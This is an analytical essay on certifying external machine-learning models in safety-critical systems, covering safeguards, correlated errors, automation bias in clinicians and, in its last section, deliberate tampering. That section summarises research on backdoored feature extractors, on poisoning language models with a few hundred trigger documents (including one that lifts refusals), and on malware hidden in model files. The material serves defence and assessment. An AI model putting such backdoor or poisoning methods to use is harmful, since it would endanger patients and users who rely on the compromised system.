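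IEC 61508 gives little direct help with machine learning. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, the 2010 edition does not recommend artificial intelligence above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This is a weaker obstacle than it sounds, because the entry concerns using artificial intelligence to correct faults, and a developer may still use a technique that is not recommended by justifying it to the assessor. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German body that deals with workplace safety in standards, concludes that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on the subject.

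ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, was meant to fill the gap. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, it covers topics including transparency, attacks and the difficulty of verification, but does not prescribe a single method. Nemko Digital, part of a certification business, notes that the report does not translate the integrity levels into numerical requirements for AI. Neither document forbids a neural network at SIL 3 or gives a developer a settled way to justify one. Because the developer has to prove that the function is safe, the lack of an accepted method has much the same effect as a ban. Railway engineers are deciding by function where to accept machine learning. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to their software standard would acknowledge its potential in areas that are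 not safety-critical.

Banks have faced a similar problem and reached a different conclusion. They traditionally validate a model by studying how it turns inputs into outputs. At three roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants said that this emphasis "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex models. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around the whole system (Bank of England, 2026). Members of the Bank's AI Consortium also stressed validation by outcomes in June 2026, but the models inside a system can change independently of one another, which complicates matters, according to the Bank of England's minutes.

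The participants spoke anonymously for firms that want to use these models, and the summary does not report how many disagreed. Even if they are right that nobody can validate a complex model by understanding it, a safety engineer could take that as a reason not to let such a model control a shutdown valve. Banking is also unusually well suited to validation by outcomes, because a bank processes huge numbers of payments and can often reverse a mistake. A shutdown valve may have to close only once in ten years, and it must work that time.

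The bankers' reply also doesn't address part of the engineers' demand, because knowing how a supplier made a model is different from understanding how the model works. Even if nobody can understand a model, its supplier could keep full records of the data, staff and training runs used to make it, and those records would help an assessor.

### Where the position is strongest

The shutdown valve is the clearest case for exclusion. It needs only a pressure reading and a fixed limit, and engineers know how to certify the result. An opaque model could improve the valve very little and would remove most of the evidence that the valve is safe. The argument also fits credit scoring, because the inputs have plain meanings and interpretable models have done well on them. In military targeting, the argument for exclusion is that adversaries have strong reasons to tamper with a model, but the alternative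 may be another opaque model with better records.

The case for exclusion is much harder to apply to skin-cancer screening, because no readable model is as accurate and doctors working without the software will also miss some cancers. Better readable models could change that. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a readable neural network for tabular data that beat established readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and fell slightly below XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting method, on three of them. A similar result for medical images, on patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data, would extend the case for exclusion to skin-cancer screening.

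The case for exclusion would narrow if suppliers opened their training records to assessors, which would answer much of the objection about traceability. It would also narrow if opaque models still outperformed readable ones on tabular data after both sides had been free to correct the data and the systems had run for several years. Rudin has proposed banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal, which would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task, would produce some of the missing evidence.

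## The case for using external models with independent safeguards

A shutdown valve can also allow operators to use a model that nobody can certify. Suppose the operator of a pressure vessel buys a model that adjusts the burner to save fuel. Nobody can predict exactly what the model will do, but the valve has its own pressure sensor and closes at a fixed limit whatever the model does. Engineers certify only the valve. Supporters of this arrangement argue that a system can be safe even if one part is untrustworthy, as long as something else stops that part from causing serious harm.

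In the simplest case,

accidents per year = (times per year the model creates a danger) × (chance that the safeguard fails).

If the model drives the pressure past the limit once a month and the valve fails to close one time in 1,000, the plant can expect 12 / 1,000 = 0.012 accidents a year, or about one every 83 years. The operator can calculate this without understanding the model, but needs a rough estimate of how often it drives the pressure past the limit. If a saboteur made the model do so every hour, the same valve would fail after about six weeks on average. The valve should therefore disconnect the model the first time it closes, which keeps the chance of an accident at one in 1,000 until somebody has investigated.

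### Four kinds of safeguard

A checker is a small program that sits between the model and the equipment. It passes the model's proposed action if that action is in a set engineers have judged safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe action. At a waterworks, for example, it could keep a model's chlorine dose between a fixed minimum and maximum. Because the program is short, engineers can prove that it never passes an action outside the set. The proof does not help if they chose the wrong limits or if the flow sensor is broken. The checker will also pass a dose that is within the limits but wrong for that day's water.

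A fallback controller takes over the equipment when the model brings it too close to danger. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the plant, a simple verified controller stands by, and a switch monitors the plant and decides which of them is in charge. The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres, the pump can raise the level by 2 centimetres a second, the switch checks the level every 5 seconds, and the simple controller needs 20 seconds to stop the pump. The level can then rise by 2 × (5 + 20) = 50 centimetres after the last reassuring check, so the switch must act at 4.5 metres. In general,

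switching level = overflow level − (fastest rise) × (checking interval + stopping time).

Below 4.5 metres, the model can run the pump in any way and the tank will not overflow. A slower fallback would need a lower switching level, which would leave less of the tank for the model to use.

A developer can also run a second, different model and compare the answers. This works best when there is a safe response to disagreement. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples from ordinary software. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, because the crew could land safely without it. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. The skin-cancer screening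 company could similarly add an extractor from another supplier and refer every patient on whom the two products disagreed.

The last option is to let a person decide. The family doctor sees the screener's advice and can refer the patient anyway. This is the easiest safeguard to add, since the doctor is already there, and the only one of the four that can use information the developer never thought of, such as a patient's remark that the mole has started to bleed.

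### Software of unknown provenance

Medical regulation already allows manufacturers to use components whose development they cannot vouch for. IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical-device software, calls such a component software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. SOUP already exists, is widely available and was never meant for a medical device. The manufacturer remains responsible for the device and takes on extra duties for the component. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) lists these duties by clause. The right-hand column applies them to the skin-cancer screener.

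| Clauses | Manufacturer's duty | Example for the screener |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.5 and 5.1.7 | Plan integration, testing and risk management | Plan tests of the classifier and extractor together, and a response to missed melanomas |
| 5.3.3 and 5.3.4 | Specify function, performance and hardware | Require 6,144 numbers per photograph within a set time |
| 7.1.3 | Evaluate the faults that the component's maintainer publishes | Judge whether a fault that Google announces could harm patients |
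| 7.4.1 and 7.4.2 | Manage the risks of changes | Reassess the screener before adopting a new version of the extractor |

The manufacturer also keeps a register of all such components.

Stirbu and colleagues, who work at two Finnish companies and the University of Helsinki, proposed applying these duties to third-party models, whether the developer builds the model in as a library, calls it as an online service or loads it as data while the program runs. They would also require the supplier's documents to describe at least the input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions it produces, in enough detail for the manufacturer to reduce the risks. The manufacturer would use a validation dataset, if there is one, to confirm that it has integrated the model correctly, and would examine the model for security threats. It would also have to keep versions of the data and the training experiments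 as well as the code, and monitor the finished device for bias that develops in use.

The proposal by Stirbu and colleagues is short, and they did not test it on a product. Some of the duties also fit models badly. The screening company can easily specify that the extractor must return 6,144 numbers, but an extractor could meet that requirement without its numbers distinguishing a melanoma from a harmless mole. The duty to evaluate published faults depends on the supplier finding and publishing them, but a model's weakness on one kind of skin may never appear in a list of bugs. Stirbu and colleagues also note that checking whether the monitoring suits the model may require the training data, which the buyer of an external model usually does not have.

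The SOUP rules nevertheless counter one argument for excluding external models. Regulators do not require a full record of how every component was developed, and they let a manufacturer compensate with controls elsewhere in the device. But the rules only require the manufacturer to look for such controls, and whether an effective one exists depends on the device.

### Guidance for operational technology

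Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, as in power stations and waterworks. The fullest official advice on using models in OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

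The agencies want operators' contracts to require vendors to disclose which AI features a product contains, where the models come from and where they run. The contracts should also require vendors to tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and they should be able to switch AI features off.

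Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how far performance may fall before switching, and update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways AI can fail. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access back into it. In their fictional example, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Such a model only needs to read the plant's data, so a wrong prediction might lead the crew to replace a part too early, but the model could not control the generator. Limiting the AI to reading data is a strong safeguard that takes little effort for any task that needs only advice.

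CISA and its partner agencies are firmest about large language models (LLMs). They conclude that LLMs and similar systems "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may be unreliable and can fabricate plausible information. They base this on general weaknesses of the technology rather than on trials in plants, and "almost certainly" does not rule out every exception. The restriction covers only safety decisions. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies describe LLMs as typical of a company's business systems, where they may analyse data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models as typical of the layers closer to the machinery.

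They write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," and advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. But they warn that trouble can escalate before anyone notices, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. The guidance is voluntary and amounts to a compromise with the case for exclusion, since it would keep language models away from safety decisions but admit other models if the plant can run without them.

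### When safeguards fail together

Two safeguards give much more protection than one only if they tend to fail on different occasions. Suppose that two checks each miss a share *m* of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss *m*² of the faults. With *m* at 1%, that is 0.01%, or one fault in 10,000. Now suppose that a share *c* of each check's misses has a cause that defeats both checks at once. The share that both miss becomes

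*cm* + [(1 − *c*)*m*]².

With *c* at 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 0.11%. So when a tenth of the misses share a cause, which engineers call common-cause failure, about eleven times as many faults get through as when all the misses are independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
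| 10% | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.503% | 0.500% |

The last column assumes that the common cause defeats all three checks. At 10%, the third check adds almost nothing, and more checks could not bring the figure below *cm*, which is 0.1%. The developer would do better to find the common cause and remove it. It might be a sensor that feeds both checks, a mistake in the specification, a tampered model from which both models in use derive, or a supplier on which both depend.

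Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

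Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed all of the same tests. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs, and some of these shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees.

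Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other problems, and that using several versions could still improve reliability, though by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results was wrong, so two programs that failed together may have given different answers. A system like the A310's, which only needs to detect a disagreement, would have caught some of those cases. Supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

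### Correlated errors in language models

Companies that train language models have more in common than those students did, because they draw heavily on the same public internet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models agreed on 60% of their joint errors, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

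Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first leaderboard, and about seven points more often on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and, where known, shared designs. A developer who chooses the best available model to check another very good one may therefore get a poor check. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to grade the answers of others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

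Some of this agreement may be spurious. If the official answer to a question is wrong, models that give the right answer will be counted as making the same error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but these are also inflated. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and subtracting the same outcome from every model's forecast raises the correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw.

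A second model can also be useful when its errors are correlated with the first's. In the four-option test, comparing two models would still expose about 40% of their joint errors, along with every error that only one of them makes. The skin-cancer screener has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong about a patient always agree, and comparing them cannot expose any of their joint errors. Skin-image models may not share as many errors as language models do, but the screening company would have to measure this before relying on a second model.

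### People as a safeguard

A doctor has different training from the model and can examine the patient, but is likely to make different mistakes only if they form an independent opinion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, and several experiments have measured it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the largest effect. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

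| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the relevant one when a person is the safeguard. Even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. However, the readers always saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the same 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly without one.

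A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a nonexistent aneurysm, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune to this bias, and the mammogram results suggest that they are not.

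Training does not seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

People do not always defer to AI advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall and more on its correct advice than on its incorrect advice. The skin-cancer screener's users are family doctors, who need it because they are not dermatologists,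 so the dermatologists' results are only mildly reassuring.

Better design can help people judge a model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, three of which came with wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light showing how accurate three models from different families rated the advice for that case. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the other models' ratings. But it suggests that a second model can be useful even when its errors are correlated with the first one's, if it prompts a person to recheck the advice.

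A simpler measure is to have the doctor record a judgement before seeing the model's output, and to refer the patient if either favours referral. If the doctor alone would miss 20% of the 200 melanomas a year in the earlier example, and the model alone 10%, a doctor who simply follows the model would miss 20. Using both judgements would miss only 2%, or four, if their misses are independent. The true figure would probably be between four and 20, since some melanomas are hard for both to detect. This measure would also lead to more referrals of healthy patients and take a few minutes of the doctor's time, which the clinic may have bought the software to save.

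Doctors' own skill may also decline as they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy. They looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

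If the decline is real, a hospital's fallback gets weaker the longer the hospital relies on the model, and the hospital discovers this when the model fails. But the study was observational, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The decline remained after adjustment for several factors, although Zhou thinks some distortion probably remains. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects detection. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Zhou also cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. A hospital's doctors could therefore lose some unaided skill and still find more adenomas overall, provided the AI is nearly always available.

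### Where a simple check is possible

The best safeguards in this section are simple and work without the model, but they are available only for some functions. To build one, an engineer needs a limit that separates safe conditions from dangerous ones, a way to measure whether the system has crossed it, and a safe action to take when it has.

| Function | What a simple check can enforce | What can still go wrong |
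|---|---|---|
| Controlling a pressure vessel | A fixed maximum pressure | Wasteful operation below the limit |
| Dosing chlorine | A minimum and a maximum dose | A wrong dose within the range |
| Approving payments | A cap on each payment and on the daily total | Theft below the cap |
| Controlling a power grid | Limits on voltage and on the load of each line | A needless shutdown that cuts people off |
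| Screening for skin cancer | A minimum image quality, and referral for listed warning signs | A missed melanoma without those signs |

The pressure vessel meets all the conditions. A bank cannot tell from the amount alone whether a payment is fraudulent, but it can decide how much it is prepared to lose in a day. The grid has good limits but often no safe state, because switching off a line can overload others and a blackout is a disaster. An independent controller would have to keep the grid running, and would be much harder to verify than a valve.

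Diagnosis barely meets the conditions. No simple program can tell a wrong answer of "do not refer" from a right one, since that would require a diagnosis. The screening company can only check the answer with a second model or a doctor, and the evidence for both is mixed. It can still limit the harm from wrong "do not refer" answers by using the model only to add referrals to those the doctor would have made anyway. This protects patients only as long as doctors keep judging for themselves.

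The case for safeguards is very strong for machinery with a clear limit and a safe state, and for models that only give advice that is easy to check. For diagnosis, it depends on how often the doctor and the model miss the same patients, which developers seldom measure. They could measure this by planting known faults and counting how many get past every check. Ruling out the joint miss rate of 0.11% with 95% confidence would require about 2,800 planted faults with no joint miss. Confirming the 0.01% rate expected if the doctor and the model missed patients independently would require about 30,000. The planted faults would also have to resemble real ones.

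For the most critical equipment, testing alone cannot show that a safeguard will fail independently of the model. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such systems need. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Engineers have to rely instead on keeping the safeguard simple and physically separate from the model.

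Medicine is easier to study because its errors are much more common. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to two groups. In one, doctors would record their own judgement before seeing the model's advice, and either the doctor or the model could trigger a referral. In the other, doctors would see the model's advice before deciding. Researchers would then follow up every patient to find the missed cancers. If the true miss rates were 2% and 10%, as in the example above, the study would need about 140 melanomas in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more melanomas if patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. Having doctors work without the software on random days over several years would show whether they were losing their skill.

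## Deliberate tampering with supplied models

An independent safeguard limits the harm from a model's wrong answers. How much a developer should spend on one depends partly on whether anyone is likely to cause wrong answers on purpose. Researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker could make a supplied model give wrong answers, but most publicly recorded attacks are cruder. Criminals use a model as bait and steal passwords from the people who download it.

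An attacker can alter a finished model's parameters, poison the data it learns from, or hide harmful code in the files around it.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered parameters | A copy of the model and a way to get the altered version to the developer | The model gives wrong answers that the attacker chose |
| Poisoned training data | Access to a place where the supplier collects data, such as a public website | The model learns hidden behaviour or false information |
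| Harmful code in files | A developer who downloads and opens the files | The attacker gains access to the developer's computer |

A model whose file contains harmful code may still give good answers. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, a review article, separates malicious code in model files from backdoors that act through the model's outputs. Developers need different defences against the two, and evidence that one is common gives little reason to think the other is.

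### Altered parameters

Suppose an attacker wants the skin-cancer screener to miss one person's melanoma. The screener computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the supplier's extractor and *g* is the company's classifier. The attacker publishes an altered extractor *f*′ and hopes the company will use it. If *x*₀ is the photograph of that melanoma, the attacker wants

*g*(*f*′(*x*₀)) = "do not refer",

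while *g*(*f*′(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)) for practically every other photograph. This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and *x*₀ is its trigger. The photograph needs no special mark, and the doctor who submits it need not know about the attack.

Ji and colleagues tested the idea on four systems that screened for skin cancer, recognised spoken digits, verified faces and steered a car. Their attacker did not know which classifier the developer would add, how the developer would tune the system or what data they would use. The attacker had the genuine extractor, one input for the system to misread and, for the three systems that classify, one example of the class that input should be mistaken for. For the skin cancer screener, the input would be a photograph of a melanoma and the example a photograph of a harmless mole. The attack makes small changes to the extractor that move the melanoma's vector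 towards the mole's and disturb other vectors as little as possible.

Ji and colleagues then took the developer's role, building a complete system on each altered extractor and tuning all of it. They tried about 100 targets for each system.

| System | Attack success | Accuracy change on the extractor's original data | Accuracy change on the developer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer screening | 98% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
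| Spoken digits | 96% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Face verification | 97% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The paper's introduction reports a change of under 0.2% for speech, but that figure applies to the extractor's original training data. The developer would see the larger figure in the last column, which would still be very hard to notice. The skin-cancer test set had about 648 images, so a change of 0.3% is two images. In a set that small, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about three percentage points either way. The developer also has no untampered version of the system to compare against.

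Logistic regression shows why the attacker does not need to know the classifier. It gives each vector a score, positive for "refer" and negative for "do not refer", and the score changes at a steady rate as the vector moves in a straight line. If the melanoma scores +2 and the harmless mole −3, a vector a fraction *t* of the way from the melanoma to the mole scores 2 − 5*t*, which turns negative once *t* passes 0.4. Another classifier would have a different crossing point, but any classifier of this type that labels both photographs correctly must change its answer somewhere between their vectors.

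Ji and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the classifiers developers add are usually simple enough to behave almost linearly. When they tried three more complicated classifiers for skin cancer, the attack still succeeded 80% to 99% of the time, and 73% of the altered extractors worked against every design. Freezing the extractor gave no protection either, as the attack on a frozen extractor in the speech system succeeded every time. The screening company freezes its extractor and adds a small classifier, which leaves the attacker's changes intact.

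Full tuning hardly helped against the attack. In the skin-cancer system, the attack's success rate settled at around 96% no matter how long the tuning went on. This makes sense because tuning adjusts the parameters to reduce errors on the developer's own examples, which don't include the attacker's target, so nothing pushes the extractor to treat the target correctly again.

The steering system combined three extractors, one for each camera. When Ji and colleagues altered only the extractor for the central camera, the squared error in the steering angle on the targeted scenes was 0.22, compared with an average of 0.018 for the untampered system. When they altered all three to work together, the error rose to 0.67. A developer who takes several models from one compromised source therefore gets little protection from using more than one.

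Ji and colleagues attribute the attack's precision to large networks' capacity to memorise exceptions. To test this, they removed a quarter and then half of the face network's filters (the units that detect patterns) and retrained it. At one attack strength, attack success was 28% higher on the full network than on the half-sized one, but accuracy was also 13.3% higher. Simplifying the network therefore made it harder to sabotage but less accurate. Adding random noise to the parameters had a similar effect. In the skin-cancer system, enough noise to cut attack success to 88% also reduced accuracy by 7.5%.

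The experiment leaves open whether the attack would work on a new photograph of the same target. Ji and colleagues also tried slightly different versions of each target, made by adding noise and blur to the same image, and nearly all of these fooled the systems too. But a family doctor would take a new photograph of the mole, at another angle and in different light, so an attacker who had only an old picture might fail. Face verification suits the attacker better, since people can photograph their own faces as often as they like before presenting them to the system.

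Zhang and colleagues had attacked a similar skin-cancer system in 2017, but their paper gives conflicting figures for the share of the extractor's parameters they changed. The figure is 3.3% in the abstract, 3.3 per thousand (0.33%) in the introduction, 0.34 per thousand (0.034%) in the results table, and 0.03% in the summary of results. The table is the best guide because it reports the measurements. In a network of about 24 million parameters, 0.034% is roughly 8,000 parameters.

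With those changes, the system classified melanomas as benign in 99.9% of trials, according to the same table. The text elsewhere gives an 80% success rate for changes of apparently the same size, so the headline claim of 100% needs some caution. The tampered system also disagreed with the untampered one on 3.26% of other images, although training the same network twice also produces some disagreement.

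This attacker held half of the developer's training images, whereas the later attack, in 2018, needed none of the developer's data. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a system that predicts diagnoses from hospital records, and varied how many training records the attacker had. With 1,000 of the roughly 4,500 records, the attack succeeded in 73% to 94% of trials, depending on the disease and the classifier. With 100 records, it succeeded in 55% to 91%.

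Later researchers tampered with language models in a similar way. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights was enough to plant incorrect biomedical facts while maintaining performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers tested this with 1,025 false facts. A false fact about a drug can harm more people than a backdoor tied to one photograph, because every doctor who asks about that drug may get the false answer, but this also makes somebody more likely to notice it.

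That study dates from 2024, and suppliers now sell much larger models. The experiment with the reduced face network suggests that precise tampering is easier in larger networks, but it tested only three versions of one network, so it is weak evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

The attacker must also get the altered model into the product. With an online service, the attacker has to corrupt an employee or break into the supplier's servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can publish an altered copy under a plausible name. A developer can detect the alteration by comparing the copy's checksum with one from the genuine supplier, but Ji and colleagues cite earlier work which found that many public models did not match their published checksums. A developer who is used to harmless mismatches will probably ignore one caused by tampering.

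### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data, without needing access to the model itself. Because the supplier's own training creates the backdoor, the published file is genuine and its checksum is correct. The supplier may not know that anything is wrong.

Training adjusts a model to reproduce the patterns in its data. If a rare phrase always comes before a certain kind of text, the model can learn to produce that text whenever the phrase appears in its input. Since the phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, the rest of the data doesn't correct this behavior.

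Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training language models from scratch. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, normally on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

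Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by how much less predictable the text became after the trigger. One hundred documents were not enough to poison a model, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

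The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

Earlier work had assumed shares of the training data such as 0.1%, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could publish 250 documents where a supplier will collect them, but publishing 155,000 would be a large operation.

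More clean data may dilute the poisoned examples, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem roughly to cancel out. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time to make a trigger switch its output from English to German. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Phrases that resembled the trigger seldom caused the switch, so a tester who guessed nearly the right phrase would probably still miss the backdoor.

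Gibberish is easy to spot, and a doctor who received it would ignore it. The fine-tuning experiments are more worrying. Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Anyone who supplies a developer with tuning data could attempt this attack. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, but that nobody has closely studied how practical an attack through contractors would be.

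The attack may be harder in practice for two reasons. First, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in the language-switching experiment, and commercial suppliers do much more training after the first stage. Second, the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. The required number of documents stayed flat across a twentyfold range of model sizes, which is good evidence against the old assumption, but it might still rise for much larger models.

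For medical models, the risk depends on where the training data comes from. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study in breast cancer, argues that language models are extremely vulnerable because they learn mainly from public web content and crowdsourced information. It also notes that some clinical models learned from de-identified hospital records. An outsider can edit a web page much more easily than a hospital record. Derm Foundation learned partly from captioned pictures on the public web, so someone could in principle have planted images there. But Souly and colleagues tested only text, so their figure of 250 should not be applied to images.

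The attacker also has to get the trigger into the finished system's input. This is easy when a bank's model reads letters from customers, since any customer can include the trigger phrase, but much harder when a model reads only the pressure sensors in a locked plant. A developer can therefore judge part of the risk by listing who can choose the model's inputs, even without knowing anything about the training data.

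Attackers who can choose a model's inputs may not need a backdoor. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* notes that carefully written prompts can get harmful answers even from commercial models with many protections. A model trained in-house could have the same weakness, so this is a poor argument against outside suppliers in particular.

### Harmful code in model files

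Some file formats for models can hold code as well as numbers. The best known is pickle, which many Python programs use to store models. Opening a pickle file can run code that its author put there, so a malicious file may do damage before the model processes any input. Safer formats, such as safetensors, store only the model's data.

In 2024, the security company JFrog found roughly 100 uploads on Hugging Face that performed hidden, unwanted actions when loaded. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), reposted from Ars Technica, reports that most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. A year later, ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models that gave an outsider control of the user's computer. *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports that they had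 apparently been on the hub for more than eight months. Their files were deliberately malformed, and the hub's scanner reported an error without recognising the dangerous code. These models also looked more like a test of a method than a targeted attack.

The incidents of 2026 were more clearly criminal. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that the attackers copied the real model's description almost word for word and added a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository reached first place on the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers probably inflated this number to make the repository look trustworthy, and that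 investigators then found six more repositories with a similar program.

The case weakens the argument that a widely used external model is safer because somebody will find its faults. Somebody found this fault quickly, but a developer who took the download count as proof of many satisfied users would have been badly misled.

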